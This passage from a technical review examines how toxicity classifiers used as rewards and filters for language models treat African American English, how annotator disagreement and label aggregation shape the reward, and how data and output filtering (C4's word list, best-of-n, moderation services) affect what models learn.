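Whether that is a fault depends partly on what AAE speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A chatbot that answers well in standard English may suit many of them, as long as it understands questions asked in AAE.

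### Preference training and covert bias

A model can also treat people differently because of their dialect without writing anything offensive, which researchers call covert bias. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on human preferences changes this bias. They reviewed the literature and report finding no earlier study of how such training affects a model's biases.

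Their measure adapts an experiment from the 1960s in which people heard the same message in two accents and described the speakers. The language model instead reads a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is", with a tweet in the gap, and the researchers record how likely it is to continue with a given trait, such as "lazy" or "brilliant". For a trait $t$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, where $x_i$ is the AAE version and $y_i$ the standard one, the score is

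$$q(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE. Since the tweets in each pair mean the same thing, differences in content can't easily explain the result.

Barnhart and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used DPO, a related method called ORPO, and a form of reinforcement learning called RLOO. Before training, the model associated very negative and very positive traits with AAE and neutral ones with standard English. The pattern was much the same after all three kinds of training.

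After DPO, the average score rose by 0.175, so a typical trait became about 19% more likely after an AAE tweet relative to a standard one. Because scores rose for good and bad traits alike, the model's associations with AAE speakers didn't become much more or less favorable overall. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, as developers usually do, the rise after DPO was only 0.053. The overall pattern remained even when the preference data was translated into AAE. Associations with explicit words for racial groups were easier to change.

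More extensive training doesn't clearly help either. Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3 came closest to treating good and bad traits alike, but it associated nearly all traits with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues had limited computing power and trained only a small set of added weights, so more extensive training might have changed their models more too.

The RLOO run comes closest of these experiments to directly testing dialect bias under reinforcement learning. Its reward model was one of the 17 that Mire and colleagues examined, and one of the six that favoured mainstream English in both the rule-translated and the human-written pairs. But Barnhart and colleagues looked at how the policy judges people who write AAE, not at how well it understands AAE or how often it writes it. Measuring the policy's perplexity on paired tweets before and after training, as Xu and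 colleagues did with GPT-2, would help show whether the reward model's preference had passed into the policy.

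## What disagreement among annotators does to the reward

Annotators sometimes mislabel a text because they misread its dialect, but they also disagree about texts they all understand, such as a joke about religion that one finds harmless and another finds hateful. A toxicity classifier learns from their combined judgements, so the method of combining them determines whose objections lower the reward.

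### How much annotators agree

The share of texts on which two annotators agree can be misleading. If nearly all comments are harmless, two people who label at random but rarely choose "toxic" will still agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much annotators of the same text disagree, and $D_e$ is how much labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would disagree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Suppose 20% of all labels are "toxic". Two random labels would differ $2\times0.2\times0.8=32\%$ of the time. If two annotators of the same comment differ 16% of the time, they agree on 84% of comments, but alpha is only $1-0.16/0.32=0.5$.

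Alpha values around 0.5 or lower are common for toxicity. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had at least ten people judge whether each of about 116,000 Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack, and alpha was 0.45. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reports 0.32 for tweets rated under Perspective's definition. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports 0.56 for a small team of trained annotators.

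Agreement is no better on text from language models. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured 0.49 on the outputs of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) gives 0.36 for texts based on RealToxicityPrompts but 0.72 for a second dataset, so a lot depends on which texts people rate. (The studies also code the answers differently, so small gaps between them mean little.)

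### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. Wulczyn and colleagues removed annotators who answered fewer than 70% of test questions correctly, and alpha was still only 0.45. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their disagreements while looking at each other's answers. They attributed some to error, but in other cases the differing answers were all correct.

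According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models disagree with one another much more on texts that human annotators disagree about. Random mistakes by annotators wouldn't produce that pattern, so many of these texts, or the instructions for labelling them, are probably ambiguous.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points to annotators' different values as a further cause of disagreement about hate speech and emotion. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by asking 641 American participants to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were harmless posts in AAE, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group.

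Beliefs mattered most for the racist posts. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings ($0.57^2\approx0.32$). Ratings also correlated with belief in free speech for offensive views (−0.47) and with belief that hate speech does harm (0.53). The annotator's own race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated it at 3.59.

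The associations were much weaker for the other posts. More traditional participants found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating posts in African American English (AAE) as racist, and Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE as more offensive, though some of those posts also contained slurs or swearing.

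Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, looked at identity instead of beliefs. They showed 25,500 comments from Civil Comments to three pools of American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and one made up of people in neither group. Five people from each pool rated every comment. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were only about 4.5% higher than the third pool's, and the African American pool's odds didn't differ significantly from the third pool's.

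These averages are small because larger disagreements cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the average ratings of a minority pool and the third pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, in either direction. Some of those gaps must be due to chance, since each average comes from five people. But chance wouldn't explain why 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. The pools also differed more on threats. The African American pool's odds of rating a comment as a threat were 40% higher than the third pool's, and the LGBTQ pool's were 22% higher.

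Recruitment may have made the pools look more alike than they are. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of screening questions, and the recruiting company kept those who scored best. The screening avoided ambiguous examples about the two groups, but any test with an answer key can remove people who disagree with the key along with people who aren't paying attention.

Members of a targeted group sometimes rate content about their group as less toxic than outsiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), this was true of content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, whereas Asian annotators rated content about Asian people as more toxic than outsiders did. An average dominated by outsiders can therefore be too lenient about some groups and too strict about others.

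Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. But alpha was 0.38 within each gender, so a rater's gender does little to predict how that person will rate a given answer.

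### Disagreement about emotions

People agree even less about emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with emotion labels, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for a hate-speech dataset. Both measure agreement corrected for chance, but in slightly different ways, so the comparison is only approximate. When workers picked the happiest story continuations for Ziegler and colleagues, two workers agreed 38% of the time, and chance agreement was 25%. A similar correction gives $(0.38-0.25)/(1-0.25)\approx0.17$.

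In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of rating an answer as emotionally aware, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

If a reward measures how many people would recognise an emotion, it favours obvious displays. Suppose half of readers see quiet contentment in a sentence as joy, while 95% see joy in a sentence full of exclamation marks. With $\beta=0.1$, training would multiply the odds of the louder sentence by $e^{0.45/0.1}$, or 90. This may be one reason why the policy trained by Ziegler and colleagues made its police constable smile, since almost everyone reads a smile as happy. (Film-review classifiers avoid this problem because each label comes from one person, the reviewer.)

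### From several judgements to one reward

A reward is a single number, so somebody has to combine the raters' judgements. The usual choices are to take the majority vote, use the share of raters who object (a soft label), or discard texts on which raters disagree. Welbl and colleagues also mention counting a text as toxic if any rater objects.

To compare these, suppose five random people rate each training text and the classifier learns the resulting labels perfectly. Its score then estimates how often texts like this one end up with a toxic label, and the reward is 1 minus that score. If a share $q$ of all readers would object, the soft label gives a reward of $1-q$. With majority votes, the score is the chance that at least three of five raters object:

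$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom5k q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

| Readers who object | Reward with soft labels | Majority vote | Only unanimous texts kept | Toxic if anyone objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 22% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Majority voting gives a model little reward for avoiding text that offends only a small minority. Removing whatever offends 22% of readers raises the soft-label reward by 0.22 but the majority-vote reward by only 0.07. Discarding texts on which raters disagree reduces that gain to 0.002. It also leaves the classifier with few examples of text that divides readers, since five raters would all agree less than 9% of the time about a text that offends 40% of readers. The classifier's scores for such texts would mostly be extrapolated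 from clearer cases.

Soft labels also seem to produce better classifiers. Wulczyn and colleagues trained four kinds of simple classifier on both soft and majority labels. For the best one, soft labels raised the rank correlation between its scores and the share of raters who objected from 0.59 to 0.68. They even raised the AUC for predicting the majority's verdict, from 0.959 to 0.966. A majority label is the same for a 6–4 vote and a 10–0 vote, so it loses information that helps with both tasks. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) found that training language models on the spread of labels gave better results than training them on majority labels.

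Classifiers trained on Civil Comments normally use soft labels, which record the share of raters who object to a comment, so they don't completely ignore raters in the minority. But that share still depends on who the raters are.

### A joke that offends a minority

Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a joke about group B offends 5% of A and 90% of B. The share of raters who object is

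$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.90=0.22$$

The joke scores well below the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5. With these proportions, even a text that offends everyone in B and nobody in A scores only 0.20. If half the raters came from each group and opinions within each group stayed the same, the joke would score 0.475.

If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of A and B that object, the reward is $1-(0.8a+0.2b)$. Putting this into the formula for the end point of penalised training, with $\beta=0.1$, gives

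$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{-8a}\,e^{-2b}$$

A text's relative odds are divided by $e^8$ (about 2,981) if it offends all of A, but only by $e^2$ (about 7.4) if it offends all of B. The policy therefore moves strongly away from what the majority dislikes and only weakly away from what the minority dislikes.

The effect on the policy depends on what else it could write. In the table's example, the starting model answers a prompt with a blunt insult 50% of the time, the joke 40% of the time and something harmless 10% of the time.

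| Output | A offended | B offended | Before training | After training, soft labels | After training, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt insult | 80% | 95% | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Joke about group B | 5% | 90% | 40% | 35% | 66% |
| Harmless reply | 2% | 2% | 10% | 65% | 34% |

With soft labels, the chance that a random output offends a member of A falls from 42% to 3%, and the chance that it offends a member of B falls from 84% to 33%. With majority labels, the joke becomes more common than before training, and the chance of offending a member of B falls only to 60%.

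The same weighting can suppress text that the minority accepts. Suppose a reclaimed word offends 60% of A but only 5% of B. The text scores 0.49, more than twice as high as the joke. The high toxicity scores that classifiers give to harmless African American English partly fit this pattern.

### A threat that few people recognise

Only 10% of raters might recognise a grave threat in coded language, while 40% might object to a mild rudeness. With soft labels, the threat gets a reward of 0.90 and the rudeness 0.60. With $\beta=0.1$, training would multiply the odds of the threat relative to the rudeness by $e^3$, or about 20. Majority labels give a factor of about 22. The classifier is working as intended, since its score is meant to estimate how many people object.

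Asking raters about severity helps only if the score preserves the distinctions they make. Perspective's labelling scheme offers both "toxic" and "very toxic", but Welbl and colleagues used the same options and gave both the same value when they averaged the ratings. Averaging can hide a threat even with a severity scale from 0 to 4. If 10% of raters recognise a threat in one text and rate it 4, 40% notice rudeness in another and rate it 1, and everyone else gives a 0, both texts average 0.4. They would get the same penalty because 90% of raters missed the threat.

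More raters from the same population wouldn't help, but raters from other populations might. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, raters in the two minority pools saw threats more often than raters in the third pool, although that doesn't show which raters were right.

### Experiments on the way ratings are combined

Ali and colleagues ran the closest test of these predictions. They combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 1. The experiment shows how labels affect a policy, but it used DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

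| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as many labels, and the unanimous set was tiny, so the amount of data could explain much of the difference. (The figure of 260 is an estimate from their finding that raters differed on about 85% of answers.)

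Averaging and majority voting are a fairer comparison because both leave one label per answer, and averaging still did 45% better. It may have done so mainly by reducing noise rather than by preserving minority views. Each answer had about three raters choosing from five options, so they often all chose differently, and the researchers broke ties at random. In those cases, majority voting amounts to picking one rater at random, which would explain why majority voting and picking one rater had such similar results.

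In another test, models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. A policy can therefore pick up the standards of the people who rated its training data. But GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and may share the judgement of liberal and white raters, so these differences don't show that one group's standards are better.

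Ali and colleagues also tried a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, but only to compare it with DPO. Its effect on toxicity was small (−0.020, against −0.159 for DPO on the same combined data), and they didn't vary how GRPO handled disagreement.

Some evidence also suggests that an existing reward, Perspective, reflects some annotators' views more than others'. Sap and colleagues compared its scores for racist posts with the racism ratings of different annotators. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard ($p=0.056$), and the researchers call the analysis a pilot. For posts in AAE, the scores matched the ratings of people who believe in "correct" English more closely than the ratings of people who don't, and that difference was significant.

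### Predicting particular raters

A model can predict how each annotator would rate a text, rather than the average rating, and the predictions can be combined later. *Dealing with Disagreements* does this with a separate output for each annotator. *Jury Learning* (2022) lets the classifier's user choose a jury, such as one with a set number of women or Black members, and predicts how those jurors would vote. Its average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

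Later systems focus on the people a text is about. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it, and it improved on a baseline by 22% at predicting those ratings. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) models how combinations of annotator group and target group affect toxicity ratings. Both papers are about predicting ratings, so a further experiment would be needed to find out how a policy would exploit the predictions.

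With separate predictions for each group, the reward could depend on the most offended group, $r=1-\max(a,b)$. The joke's reward would drop from 0.78 to 0.10, and after training with $\beta=0.1$ it would make up less than 0.1% of the outputs in the example. However, one group's predicted objection would be enough to lower the reward, so if the classifier wrongly predicts that a group will object to a harmless text, the predictions for other groups can't correct the mistake. This error becomes more likely as the number of groups grows.

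The plain average has practical advantages over such a scheme. If 22% of people object to a text, averaging ten raters' yes-or-no answers instead of using one reduces the standard error from 0.41 to 0.13. Wulczyn and colleagues settled on ten because more judgements added little. An average also sets a single standard, which is useful when a policy has no information about its readers and gives them all the same answer.

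A low standard error means that the average rating is precise, but that average can still differ from every annotator's view. *PEBS* (2026) makes this point about reward models trained on human preferences, where pooling fits the model to an average rater who matches no actual annotator. Standard tests may not reveal the problem. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks for reward models follow the majority's preferences, so a reward model that correctly predicted a minority's view could score lower for doing so.

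Modelling groups separately also takes more data than most projects collect. With five random raters per text and 20% of raters in group B, about a third of the texts have no rater from B ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). With ten raters the share is still 11%, and a typical text has only two raters from B. People within a group disagree so much that two raters are a poor guide to what the group thinks. Researchers would have to recruit many more people from B or rely on a model to predict their ratings.

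## The same classifiers used as filters

Developers can also use a toxicity classifier as a filter, which can shape what a language model writes without supplying a reward. They can use its scores to drop documents above a cut-off from the training data, to block a model's finished text or have the model write another, or to refuse some users' messages before the model answers.

The consequences of a wrong flag depend on what the classifier is filtering. If it wrongly flags a user's message, that user gets no answer. If it wrongly flags an output, the program can often generate another, so the user gets a different answer and probably never notices. If it wrongly flags training documents, the model learns less from documents of that kind, which affects everyone who uses it.

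### Choosing the best of several outputs

An output filter that draws $n$ texts and keeps the least toxic one is doing best-of-n, which is also a form of optimisation. To see how strong it is, rank everything the model could write for a prompt from worst to best score, and let $u$ be an output's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1. For a single random output, every value of $u$ is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the density is $n\,u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ can be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all rank below it. The divergence from the original model is therefore

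$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=10$ this comes to $2.30-0.90$, or about 1.4 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. The formula assumes that the model never writes the same output twice. If a model can write only two outputs, each half the time, then always picking the better one gives a divergence of $\log 2\approx0.69$, yet the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long texts, each very improbable, the formula is close to the true value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence.

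Best-of-n also can't make any output more than $n$ times as common, since an output has to appear among the $n$ samples before the program can choose it. The phrase in the earlier worked example appears in 1% of outputs and gets an undeservedly high score. Best-of-10 picks an output with the phrase whenever at least one of the ten samples contains it, which happens $1-0.99^{10}\approx9.6\%$ of the time. Reinforcement learning on the logit raised the phrase's share to 36% with $\beta=1$ and to 97% with $\beta=0.5$. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the size of the undeserved score doesn't affect it. To reach the divergence of 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment policy, best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples for every answer.

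This limit applies to how much best-of-n can promote a text, but not to how much it can suppress one. Suppose a model answers a prompt in African American English (AAE) 80% of the time, and the classifier ranks all of those answers below the ones in mainstream English. Best-of-10 then returns an AAE answer only if all ten samples are in AAE, so the share of AAE answers falls from 80% to $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

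### False alarms when toxic text is rare

Most filters compare each text's score with a cut-off, and how useful they are depends heavily on how rare toxic text is. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic, and catches 90 of them. If it also flags 2% of the harmless texts, it blocks 198 harmless texts, and if it flags 10%, it blocks 990.

| Toxic texts among 10,000 | False positive rate | Toxic texts blocked | Harmless texts blocked | Share of blocked texts that are toxic |
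|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10 | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The filter in the last row has the same accuracy as in the first, but toxic texts are a tenth as common, as they might be after someone detoxifies the model that writes them. Nearly all the texts the filter flags are now false positives, so a high score is weaker evidence of toxicity when the model produces less of it.

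The false positive rate can also differ between groups. If it is 2% for mainstream English and 10% for AAE, a harmless message in AAE is five times as likely to be blocked. This is hard to see in the overall rate if AAE makes up a small part of the traffic.

### Data and output filters on the same model

Welbl and colleagues compared data filters with an output filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They trained it from scratch on C4, a collection of about 365 million web pages, then trained three more versions on filtered copies of C4. The filters removed pages with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, keeping 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages.

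These cut-offs are very strict. Welbl and colleagues put a sensible cut-off for moderating comments at 0.7 to 0.9. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so the strictest filter removed about 130 pages for each one that Perspective rated more likely toxic than not.

For the output filter, they used a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments. They sampled up to four continuations and kept the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They chose a separate classifier so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade the outputs. The two classifiers aren't fully independent, though, because Jigsaw supported the labelling of Civil Comments. The last row of the table adds PPLM, which steers a model's internal representations while it writes. The scores are the usual measures over 25 continuations per prompt.

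| Filter | Pages kept | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Data, cut-off 0.2 | 85% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Data, cut-off 0.1 | 57% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Data, cut-off 0.05 | 22% | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output | 100% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Data at 0.05, and output | 22% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
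| Data at 0.05, output and PPLM | 22% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Drawing up to four samples lowered the scores more than discarding 78% of the training data, even though best-of-4 has a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. A small change in the output distribution is enough to lower the scores when most of what a model writes is already harmless.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their toxicity ratings also fell, and the settings ranked in mostly the same order as they did on Perspective's scores, so the filters did make the text less offensive. The raters found the filtered text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered text, with differences of at most four percentage points.

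High scores, though, became much less trustworthy. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones in the filtered models' text than in the original model's, and the gap widened as the filtering got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective flagged as likely toxic were harmless according to the raters. One harmless text that scored 0.90 described a pale ale with fennel pollen. (With all three methods combined, only three sampled texts were left in the top band, so the result for that combination rests on very little.)

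The texts still flagged as toxic after filtering also often mentioned identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest data filter. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations as a rough check and considered 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. Lowering the toxicity score further would therefore remove many mentions of gay people, some of them harmless.

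### What the filtered models could no longer predict

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage by each model's loss on existing text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. With the strictest data filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the web pages that Perspective scored lowest and by 0.90 on those that scored 0.5 or more, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.2 and 2.5. The filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. They saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets, so the damage probably comes more from which pages were missing than from how few were left, but they don't report a model trained on an equally small random sample.

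Data filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among four American ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss also rose more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on white-aligned tweets, as Xu and colleagues found for GPT-2.

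Perspective made the filtered model look biased in another way. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, the toxicity probability after filtering was 0.22 for AAE prompts and 0.14 for white-aligned ones. But human raters gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts each.

Even the loss can miss a severe bias. Welbl and colleagues imagine an output filter that rejects any text mentioning a female actor. If it accepts such a text only once in 100 million tries, the model practically never writes about actresses. But the filter lowers the probability of a whole text by a fixed factor, and the loss spreads this over all the tokens. For a text of $T$ tokens and an acceptance rate of $\epsilon$, the loss per token rises by at most

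$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

For 100 tokens and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, that is 0.18, about as much as the strictest data filter added on the least toxic web pages. A large gap in loss between two groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

### The word list behind C4

The "unfiltered" model in these experiments was trained on filtered data, because C4 already excluded every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. It isn't a trained classifier, but it makes the same mistake as a classifier that relies on individual words, and it can't use context to correct it.

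In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without applying the list to see what it had removed. It had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. Removed pages were on average about three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

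The gap between dialects was even larger. The list removed 42% of the pages in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. AAE made up 0.07% of what remained.

The dialect labels come from a statistical model trained on tweets, and it works badly on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of AAE read a sample of the C4 pages the model had labelled as AAE. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% is therefore partly the removal rate for pages about hip hop, which is also a loss, but a different one from losing pages written in AAE.

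Newer filters don't clearly treat the dialect better. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or general quality on web pages from a 2024 collection, and 13 of them were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. They didn't match the pages for content, so part of the difference may lie in the subjects. The native speakers also thought that 29% of the AAE texts still in C4 were inappropriate for a language model to write, and some of those texts came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Simply switching the filters off would keep more of this material along with the rest. (The readers rarely agreed about which texts were inappropriate, so the 29% is rough.)

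### Audits of moderation services and guard models

Companies can rent filters for inputs or outputs. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit, which found that Perspective missed most of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, also measured how often five commercial services flagged harmless text. The fourth column shows how many of the 9,900 harmless texts in the base-rate example each service would wrongly flag at its Civil Comments error rate. HateXplain, in the last column, is a collection of short social media posts.

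| Service | Toxic comments missed, Civil Comments | Harmless comments flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless texts blocked out of 9,900 | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 327 | 42.3% |
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 743 | 44.2% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 1,693 | 41.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 2,020 | 61.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 5,782 | 76.8% |

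The comments in this test were easier to classify than ordinary traffic, because Hartmann and colleagues used only those on which all annotators agreed. A company could also lower the false positive rate by raising the cut-off, but it would then miss more toxic text. The HateXplain rates may be too high, because the dataset's labels contain mistakes. When two of the researchers reread a sample of texts that Perspective had supposedly flagged by mistake, they judged 13% of them hateful.

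Identity terms caused many of the false alarms. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The researchers also tested sentences in which they changed only the group named. Replacing the majority group's term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. The effect was weak or reversed for Latino and Asian people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

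The best recent evidence on dialect comes from filters that check requests to image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote the same prompts in several varieties of English. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its false positive rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter, OMod, missed more toxic content when it was written in dialect. Because the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, differences in content can't explain these results, though they could explain the results for C4. The direction of the error depends on the filter, so correcting for it requires testing the filter in use.

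Guard models such as Llama Guard, which apply a written policy, can in principle take context into account. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them with a word list of the kind used for C4. Agreement with the list, corrected for chance, was 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard, where 1 would be perfect. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard thus flag many of the same texts as the list. They may be reacting to the same words, or many texts with those words may really break the rules, and the agreement score fits either explanation. Llama Guard agreed less partly because it was checking for other things. In one group of texts, more than two thirds of its verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property.

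Errors also vary between languages. In their 2026 review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. German text got higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages. With one cut-off for all languages, a filter would let Hindi insults through and block harmless German. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that the performance of guard models also differs across African languages, and *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages and English, reports gaps between languages both in recognising unsafe requests and in refusing them.

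### When filtered text trains the next model

A data filter removes text before training, so the model can't learn anything that appears only in that text. Evaluating the model with the same classifier won't reveal the gap, because a model trained on very little African American English (AAE) writes little of it, and the classifier gives its output a low toxicity score.

Output filters can have the same effect once a model's outputs become training data. Welbl and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a model has learned to imitate its corpus perfectly and a developer trains a new model on the outputs that pass a filter. The result is the same as if the developer had filtered the original corpus. The filter's errors are then part of the new model's weights, and switching the filter off no longer removes them. Meta did something similar in practice when it fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n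 outputs selected by its own reward models.

If a model exactly copies the text that passed a fixed cut-off, applying the same filter to its output removes nothing more. Repeating best-of-n still has an effect, because each round again selects the highest-scoring outputs. If each new model exactly copies the outputs selected in the previous round, two rounds of best-of-10 with the same classifier are equivalent to taking the best of 100 outputs from the original model, and three rounds are equivalent to taking the best of 1,000.

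| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent $n$ | Largest possible divergence | Share of outputs with the misjudged phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% |

Real models copy imperfectly and developers usually mix in other data, both of which would slow this down. But the bound of 1.4 nats holds only for a single round, and after three rounds the phrase is more common than it was after reinforcement learning with $\beta=0.5$.

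## Repairs to the reward and how far each goes

A classifier's mistakes can grow from one model to the next, so it makes sense to correct them before training a model on its scores. Researchers have cleaned the classifier's training data, taught the classifier about social groups, taken the reward from the policy's internal activity, and replaced the classifier with a language model. Several of these repairs reduced the error they targeted, but few studies checked what else a policy learned from the repaired reward.

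### Correcting the labels

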